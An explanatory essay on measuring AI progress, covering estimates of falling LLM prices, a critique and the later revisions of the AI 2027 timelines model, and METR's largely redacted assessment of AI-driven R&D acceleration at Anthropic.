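An earlier study by Epoch AI, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. ("LLM" stands for large language model, and "inference" means running a trained model.) Epoch AI took the models that reached a given score, in order of release, kept each one that was cheaper than all the earlier ones, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their prices. It repeated this on six benchmarks, starting a new series each time a model set a record.

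Changing only the score level makes a large difference to how fast prices appear to fall. GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. The cheapest model with at least that score cost 50 cents a year later, 13 cents in May 2024 and 12 cents in December 2024. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but the first and last prices alone give 27-fold a year, and almost all of the fall came before June 2024.

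The trend line for the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53 percent on the same exam falls about 900-fold a year, the highest rate in the study. It is based on four prices over seven months, and four was the minimum Epoch AI accepted. The first three prices, $7.50, $6.00 and $2.19, fell only about 29-fold a year. Most of the 900-fold rate comes from the fourth, the 12-cent price of Microsoft's small model Phi 4.

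The measured rate also depends on the starting date. When Epoch AI excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Epoch AI took this as a sign of recent acceleration but warned that the fastest drops might not last. Starting each series with a record-setting model probably also raises the rates, given the later finding that prices fall fastest just after a record.

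The rate at which AI gets cheaper can differ even between two benchmarks in the same subject. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold a year on another.

The round figure of a tenfold price drop each year comes from people who build or fund AI. Appenzeller, of the investment firm a16z, gave it in *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave it in 2025. It agrees well with the longest series in Epoch AI's 2025 table, in which the price of matching GPT-3's score on a test of general knowledge fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 7 cents in October 2024, or between 10- and 11-fold a year. Tenfold a year is a reasonable summary of those three years at a low level of performance,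 but it is little guide to how fast the price of a new model's abilities will fall.

Another choice is whether to measure the price per token or per finished task. Reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer, so they can have a low price per token and still be expensive to use. Epoch AI therefore left them out of its 2025 study but included them in 2026, when it measured cost per question. The 2025 study also compared the two measures on six trends. The largest gap was for one score on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of running the test fell 200-fold. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of whole benchmark runs and, according to Zhu, found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) measured cost per task over a single recent year and found a fall of about 30-fold.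 These per-task estimates still differ because they cover different periods and levels of performance.

### Following every model instead of the cheapest

The lowest estimates come from tracking prices across the whole market. Zhu matched about 21,000 posted prices with ability scores computed from benchmarks, and calculated two price indices for January 2025 to July 2026. The simpler index, which follows each model's own price after release, fell 7 percent a year. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price, which this index doesn't count as a saving.

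Zhu's main index corrects for that by tracking the estimated price of a fixed level of ability. That price fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found similar rates in list prices, which halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
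|---|---|---|
| Zhu, simple index | Each model's token price after release | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, main index | Token prices, adjusted for ability | 1.7-fold |
| Du | Token prices of economy models | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| a16z | Price of equivalent performance | 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question at a given score | 13-fold |
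| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given ability | 30-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest token price at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |

Zhu includes expensive models that Epoch AI ignores, but this doesn't explain most of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold. Zhu also followed the price of the cheapest model above a minimum ability. That price fell 37 percent a year when the minimum was the median ability of January 2025, and 57 percent, or 2.3-fold, when it was the top quarter. Much of the remaining gap could come from the number of tokens used per question. If the price per token halves and a newer model needs only a sixth as many tokens, the cost per question falls twelvefold. Zhu also tried to measure the price per task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. This doesn't refute Epoch AI, because Zhu's task prices covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be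 cheapest at some level.

Zhu's audit of the benchmarks raises a more serious problem for every estimate in the table that holds a score fixed. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test behaved differently for newer models, as they would if test questions had leaked into training data. A cheap model trained on the questions can match an expensive older one without being as capable, so the price of a given score falls faster than the price of a given ability. Without those six benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the main index fell 29 percent a year instead of 40. Under another treatment of measurement error, the rate dropped from 59 percent to 32. Other differences between newer and older models could also explain the pattern, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

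### Prices and costs

Nils Lehr, a reader of Epoch AI's summary, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so falling prices partly reflect investors' money. This objection applies more to the level of prices than to how fast they fall, because a constant subsidy doesn't change the rate of decline, just as a constant error in METR's task times doesn't change the slope of that trend. If subsidies explained even a factor of two in the yearly rate, a company that broke even at the start would be selling at an eighth of its costs after three years. The 2025 study looked for shrinking profit margins and found no clear evidence of them, though it didn't model the causes of the price declines.

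Another reader, Mira, pointed out that finished work also needs retries, checks and often a person's approval, and expected its total cost to fall much more slowly. For example, if a person spends $5 worth of time checking an answer that costs 30 cents to produce, making the answer free cuts the total by less than 6 percent. So we can't apply the 13-fold rate to the cost of work that people still have to check.

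### How far the trend can be extended

In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI wrote that any existing AI capability would soon be very cheap "if these trends hold up". Appenzeller thought the decline in prices might slow. Zhu rejected forecasting from the main index because half of its fall came in February and September 2025, and it didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well such trends had worked for other technologies. They took past costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and forecast later costs from earlier ones by extending the average change over the previous few years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which looked up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

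They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up instead of cancelling out. The variance of the forecast error is then

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, which requires *m* + 1 years of data. *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, so it is larger when cost changes less steadily. The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/*m* comes from error in the estimated trend, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecaster extends the trend.

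With *m* = 5, the bracket is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 5 + 25/5 = 10 for one five years ahead. The five-year forecast therefore has 8.3 times the variance of the one-year forecast and 2.9 times the typical error, which is the square root of the variance.

The paper's exact formula has another factor, (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), because forecasters must estimate *K* from the same few changes. For *m* = 5 this doubles the values to 2.4 and 20. The real errors were about twice as large again, since a good or bad year tended to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond matched them by allowing for this.

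The extra factor is a problem for AI prices because the formula works only if *m* is greater than 3. Epoch AI's benchmark costs cover three years, which is too short to use the formula with yearly data. Adding the coarser evidence, which goes back to November 2021, gives nearly five yearly changes.

Nobody knows *K* for AI prices, but DNA sequencing, the noisiest of the 53 technologies, had a *K* of 0.83. With that value and *m* = 5, the simple formula gives a typical error after five years of 0.83 × √10 = 2.6 in logarithms, or a factor of 14 in either direction. The extra factor and the carry-over together double the logarithmic error, which raises the factor to about 190. If prices fell 13-fold every year, AI would be 370,000 times cheaper in five years, so the range would run from about 2,000 to 70 million times cheaper. This range may still be too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond found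 that faster-improving technologies were also noisier, and none of theirs improved nearly as fast as AI. At 13-fold a year, a factor of 190 is about two years of progress, so a forecast of when AI will reach a given price would typically be off by about two years.

The formula also leaves out some things that matter for AI:

- It assumes a steady trend, but Epoch AI found that the price of a given score falls more slowly as the score ages. If the rate slows evenly for two years and then stays at 4.7-fold a year, a new score gets about 36,000 times cheaper in five years, a tenth of what the average rate implies.
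- It has no term for a sudden lasting change of trend, such as a shortage of chips or the end of a price war. The historical data contain some breaks of this kind, so the measured errors reflect them, but the formula can't indicate when one is coming.
- Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the middle of a trend can't know whether the technology will turn out to belong with those 13.
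- It uses no information about why costs fall. One obvious addition is the amount produced, since manufacturers learn by making things, but this may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time alone, and the two usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

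## A forecast from a simulation: the AI 2027 timelines model

Farmer and Lafond's method extends a single trend. Forecasting when AI will take over a whole kind of work requires more judgement, because the forecaster must decide how far the trend has to go, whether its pace will change and how much AI will speed up its own development. The best-known attempt to combine these judgements in one calculation supports *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 whose website drew almost a million visitors within weeks.

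*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027 and then far surpass people. Its supplement on timing, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading AI company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for each of its research engineers, using 5 percent of the company's computing power.

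They built a simple version of the model and a detailed one, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates. Each forecaster then adjusted the result for things the model leaves out, such as geopolitics. The median dates were:

| Forecaster | Simple version | Detailed version | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
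| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 |

The year in the scenario's title is the most likely one, which can be well before the median. In Lifland's simple version, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027, because the possible dates extend much further after the most likely year than before it. His 80 percent range ran from 2025 to 2039.

### Measured and guessed inputs

The simple version extends METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. These are its main inputs:

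| Input | Central value | 80 percent range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | none | Measured by METR |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months | Judgement between measured rates of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Horizon needed | Lifland: 10 years; Jurkovic: 1.5 months | 1 month to 1,200 years; 16 to 4,000 hours | Guessed |
| Chance that doublings get faster | Lifland: 45 percent; Jurkovic: 40 percent | none | Guessed |
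| Time saved on each doubling if they do | 10 percent | none | Guessed |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months | Judgement from price trends |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months | Guessed |
| Speed-up of software research from a superhuman coder | Lifland: 8.5 times; Jurkovic: 5.5 times | 2.5 to 40 times; 2 to 20 times | Guessed |

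A program draws one value from each range, with values near the center more likely, and calculates how much progress those values require. It then simulates one day at a time. Each day adds slightly more progress than the last because AI is helping with the research. When the total reaches the required amount, the program records the date and starts again with new draws. The median is the middle date from thousands of runs. The spread of dates reflects how unsure the forecasters were about their inputs. It isn't a confidence interval, and more runs wouldn't narrow it.

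The core of the calculation can be done by hand. Lifland and Jurkovic count a working year as 2,000 hours, so Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is 250 hours and Lifland's is 20,000. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes 10 doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 16.3 to reach Lifland's. If every doubling took 4.5 months, that would be 45 months for Jurkovic and 73 for Lifland, which would put the superhuman coder around the end of 2028 or in 2031. The model gives earlier medians because many runs assume faster doublings and all of them include the research speed-up.

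Lifland puts more weight on the detailed version, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The time horizon then has to grow to about a month, after which AI has to close six further gaps, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic feedback. The central guesses for these six add up to 17 months of progress for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch. All three used the same equations, so these different guesses probably account for most of the five years between the 2027 and 2032 medians.

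Lifland's estimate for working without feedback illustrates how he made these guesses. He guessed that removing one form of feedback would cost 1 to 18 months, that this covered only 5 to 50 percent of the problem, and that earlier progress would already have solved 50 to 90 percent of it. He had an AI model, o3-mini, combine the ranges into an estimate of 0.8 to 45 months, which he thought "seems roughly right". This is a reasonable way to organize a guess, but the result is still an elicited estimate.

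### Why the horizon becomes infinite

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code line by line. The main finding concerns the runs in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes *T*₀ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the doublings take *T*₀, *T*₀(1 − α), *T*₀(1 − α)² and so on. This is a geometric series, and the first *n* doublings take

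*t* = *T*₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^*n*) / α

As *n* grows, (1 − α)^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total time cannot exceed *T*₀/α. With *T*₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, that limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit within it, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value.

The same result follows from the doubling time itself. After *t* months it has fallen to *T*₀ − α*t*, so it drops by a tenth of a month every month and reaches zero in month 45. Solving the series for the horizon gives

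*H* = *H*₀ × (1 − α*t*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where *H*₀ is the starting horizon. With the model's central values this is 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58). The horizon is about 240 working years in month 40 and over nine million in month 44. After month 45 the formula breaks down. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the answer was a negative number with an imaginary part.

The simulation stops at the required horizon, before reaching infinity, so the formula could still be a fair approximation up to that point. But the limit makes other inputs matter much less than they should. If each doubling is faster than the last, the horizon takes 29 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 37 to reach Lifland's. The two forecasters disagree by a factor of 80 about what a superhuman coder needs, yet this changes the date by only eight months, compared with 28 if the doubling time were constant.

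A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a value 60 billion times smaller. The most likely date was still in the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035 because the runs without faster doublings depend on the starting value.

Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance of faster doublings, because he thinks the argument for them is stronger when tasks are long. That is a fair objection to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't explain why α should be 10 percent, and the April model included no range for that number.

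If each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the last, going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks takes about half as long as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. The argument for this speedup is that long tasks need few skills that shorter ones don't. titotal doubts this, since an amateur can get through a week-long job with tutorials and copied code, while a year-long job requires years of experience. AI models also have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Neither side has measurements of how hard year-long tasks are for AI.

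Time horizons in late 2026 don't show whether the constant-doubling or the accelerating curve is right. Twenty months after the model's starting point, and without any research speed-up, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives an 80 percent horizon of 5.4 hours, and the accelerating curve gives 12 hours. METR's November 2026 update put the 50 percent horizon of recent models at about a working week. If the 80 percent horizon is still four to six times shorter than that, it is now 7 to 10 hours, which lies between the two curves.

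### Other faults in the model

The accelerating curve had little support in the data of early 2025 either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable values, to METR's 11 data points. One was the model's accelerating curve, and the other also speeds up but never becomes infinite. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives one of a few months. Choosing between them therefore requires an argument from outside the data. Lifland agreed that his choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible.

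The research speed-up was also faulty. The simulation applied it to every run, including those labelled "exponential" in the write-up, so growth accelerated in those runs too. titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards in time and found it implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.

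In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in the same formula. They had meant only the part of the research speed multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, but the code made the whole multiplier grow that way. For example, if AI now makes research 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder will make it 8.5 times as fast, the part above 1 should grow from 0.1 to 7.5. That gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway there, but the code gave 3.06. The error moved the median by about nine months. It also explains titotal's odd result, because the faulty formula falls towards zero when run backwards, while the intended one levels off at 1, the speed of research without AI.

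Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores and concluded that AI would match the best experts in 2026, but titotal found that the code for the detailed version of the simulation didn't include this calculation. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up gave those ranges. Lifland said the fitted curve had "informed" the ranges. A reader could still easily have thought that the benchmark data determined the date.

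The fitted curve depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2.0. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the fit showed AI already close to it, at a level well below human experts. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that such a fit made no sense, because human solutions already scored higher. They were right about that, but the prediction for 2026 therefore depended on their assumed maximum as well as on the scores.

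### The graph that did not come from the model

A graph in the scenario shows METR's data points and a steep curve running through them to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario, called a later version of the graph "AI 2027's prediction". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and used to work at OpenAI, posted a new AI model's result on the graph and said it was consistent with the prediction.

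titotal couldn't reproduce the curve. The caption said each doubling gets 15 percent easier, but the model used 10 percent. The first version also left out the two oldest AI models and showed the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 30 minutes instead of 15. Later versions corrected the points. Lifland then confirmed that the curve hadn't come from the simulation and was meant to give a rough sense of it. When he plotted actual runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, they looked different, and he agreed that the graph didn't represent the model.

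This made the chart illustrative, but it was not labeled as such, and it had real data points and a logarithmic axis. This also affected how accurate the forecast seemed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that METR's 80 percent horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulated path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The forecast therefore looks either on schedule or about 50 percent too fast, depending on which line one takes as the prediction.

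### The defence of an explicit model

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty for finding the errors. They admitted that the graph was misleading and said they would explain that the "exponential" runs also accelerate. They dropped one of their arguments for faster doublings, that AI companies were releasing models sooner after training, because titotal had shown that it supported slower doublings. They also thought it plausible that RE-Bench shouldn't be in the model.

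The forecasters disagreed that the forecast was worthless. They argued that many important influences on AI progress have no good data yet, and that leaving them out of a model is also a guess, namely that they don't matter. They considered their model the least bad one available. Writing the guesses down lets other people see where a date comes from, dispute individual assumptions and build a better model.

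titotal replied in advance, in the critique's conclusion, that rough models are fine as an exercise but that people were treating this one as rigorous research and basing life decisions on it. More parameters can make a forecast worse when there are only 11 data points, because each one gives the modeller another way to arrive at the expected answer. Lifland accepted that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the result.

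The defence is a good reason to publish a model. titotal could find the faults only because the code and inputs were public, and nobody can check an intuitive guess that way. But publishing a model doesn't make its output more reliable than the guesses that went in. The model also didn't produce the scenario's date, but served as a check on Kokotajlo's opinion. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, was 2027 when the team began writing in January 2024. By February 2025 he had moved it to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the gaps convinced him.

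Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Readers would have needed it in April.

### The rebuilt model

Lifland first revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from Peter Johnson, another critic. He gave α a range and let the doublings start speeding up later in a run. The largest change was to account for diminishing returns, where each improvement in software takes more research than the last. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the simple version and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the detailed one.

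A larger revision followed in December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the whole path from present AI to superintelligence. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. For comparison with the old model, it also gives a date for the superhuman coder. With Lifland's central inputs and faster doublings, that date moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group broke down the five years roughly as follows:

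- A weaker effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives added two years. Part of this was the bug, and part was the diminishing returns that the April model had ignored.
- New values for inputs, mostly about the growth of time horizons, added one year.
- Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added one year.
- Counting the computing power that experiments need, and not only the researchers' labour, added one year.

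The group says its views changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence about AI. A reader who saw only the two dates might have concluded that AI progress had slowed sharply in 2025.

Several newspapers misread the change because they compared 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with a median from the new one. Some also attributed the website's default date to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

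### Finding the input that matters most

The rebuilt model still depends heavily on how the difficulty of each doubling changes, the input that, according to METR, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A sensitivity analysis of the simple April model shows which of its inputs matter most. Without the research speed-up, and with Lifland's threshold of ten working years, the results are:

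| Change | Months to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| Starting horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15 | 36 |
| Threshold of 1.5 months instead of 10 years | 29 |
| Each doubling 5 percent shorter instead of 10 | 51 |
| No shortening | 73 |
| First doubling time of 9 months instead of 4.5 | 74 |

The starting horizon is the best-measured input, and doubling it changes the date by one month. Halving α, which is a guess, adds 14 months. Evidence on whether doublings get easier would therefore improve this forecast much more than measuring today's models more precisely.

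Changing one input at a time can miss how inputs interact. The threshold seems fairly unimportant in the table, but without any shortening, changing it would move the date by 28 months. Kokotajlo found something similar in the rebuilt model. When he switched to a steady exponential trend and kept his other inputs, the date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date was 2030.

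The test also depends on the range of values the modeller tries. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that the ceiling on RE-Bench scores hardly affected their fitted curve, since moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. They had tried ceilings between roughly 1.75 and 2.25, all above the score of 1.5 that the AI had to reach. titotal noted that with a ceiling of 1.4 the AI would never reach that score.

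### An earlier model: biological anchors

Before there were good benchmark trends to extrapolate, forecasters often compared computers with the brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone would be able to afford it. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, so Cotra combined expected algorithmic progress and growth in computing power into a single quantity, "effective compute". The report's median date for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

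The rebuilt model still uses effective compute, but it no longer uses the brain to estimate how much is needed. AI Futures Project thinks benchmark results, particularly METR's time horizon, now give better evidence. The estimate still depends on a guess, now about which time horizon is long enough.

Forecasts of this type seem to have been wrong about the pace of progress more than about the comparison with the brain. A later model by Tom Davidson used the same approach to estimate how much computation AI would need, and added the effect of AI on research. It first gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with the newer figures the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Cotra's date depended on the same two rates, so underestimating them would have made it too late as well. These rates could be measured as time passed, unlike the difficulty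 of year-long tasks, so the forecast could be corrected without settling how an AI compares with a brain.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

The scenario contains many predictions that people can check before any superhuman coder arrives. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the predictions for 2025 with what actually happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65.

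Progress on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, was much slower than predicted. The scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The speed-up of AI research was behind the prediction, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up.

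This was a useful exercise, and few forecasters do it so openly. But the group was grading itself, and the overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first gave 58 to 66 percent. Taking all 15 predictions together gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which is a weaker indicator of what AI can do.

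In August it regraded the scenario, put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, and used 75 percent to calculate dates. Part of this rise may come from no longer counting old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those scores, for SWE-bench Verified, was among the worst misses.

The group calculated that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in mid-2027 at 75 percent. Both calculations apply one constant ratio to everything, although the individual predictions ranged from far behind schedule to slightly ahead.

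### The revisions of 2026

The medians for the automated coder moved closer during the year:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's enlarged task collection, added new AI models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

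By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon is long enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

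With this method the threshold matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. The present value matters more, and it is uncertain. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimates the effect, as a rough lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Using 4 brings the date forward to autumn 2027, and using 1.04 delays it to spring 2030.

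The group also tried extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project took as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast is robust. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would provide, because the same people chose the inputs and the methods share most of the model's equations. The group acknowledged that it might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". The forecasters had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his.

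The 80 percent ranges remained wide in August, running from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland and from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo. Although they use the same model, an automated coder arriving in 2035 would fall well within Lifland's range but years after the end of Kokotajlo's.

Since August the forecasts have also been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This makes their meaning clearer but their accuracy harder to judge. If governments or companies slow AI down and the date passes without an automated coder, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates earlier again, after METR estimated how much faster research at Anthropic had become.

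## A finding whose evidence is withheld: AI speeding up research at Anthropic

The estimate that moved those dates had come out five days earlier, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with research and development (R&D) was probably the main reason. METR's staff had seen far more internal data than outsiders normally get from a leading AI company. Readers can't see most of the evidence that persuaded them, because Anthropic removed it before publication.

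The fullest public summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team didn't ask to try any unreleased model.

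### What METR measured

The measured figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio describes growth in scores, which is only an indirect measure of growth in ability.

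Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding the latest internal models raised it to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR placed each unreleased model on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. With only the public models, one could still argue that scores jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise rose at the old pace. A lasting change of slope would matter much more for predicting next year's scores than a single jump would.

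Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Across that range, the past year brought anywhere from 13 months of progress at the old rate, which hardly counts as an acceleration, to 35 months.

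The ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison with them misleading. The size of the acceleration depends more on which explanation is right than on sampling noise.

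### What METR judged and guessed

The "about twice as fast" figure is separate from the 1.9. Most of the team reached that judgement after weighing the benchmarks, the interviews and the evidence that Anthropic later removed. It is relative to the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. METR wrote that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't have surprised it.

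METR then guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of AI's share.

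The 80 percent is therefore an elicited estimate, though from people with unusually good information. It is also the figure outsiders are least able to check. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Cotra had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

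### The redactions

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removal and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table describes the missing material in general terms, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

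Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This is a serious argument against publication, since people who worry about the pace of AI have little reason to want Anthropic's methods published, but it applies only to publication. Anthropic could still show the same evidence in confidence to a second assessor or a government, and Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full text.

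METR's work inside AI companies doesn't always involve redactions on this scale. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them had withheld anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from what METR noted in the text.

Because the evidence is withheld, readers have to judge the assessor. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it has criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found the argument in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low only because other evidence supported it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, so they weren't just confirming what they already believed.

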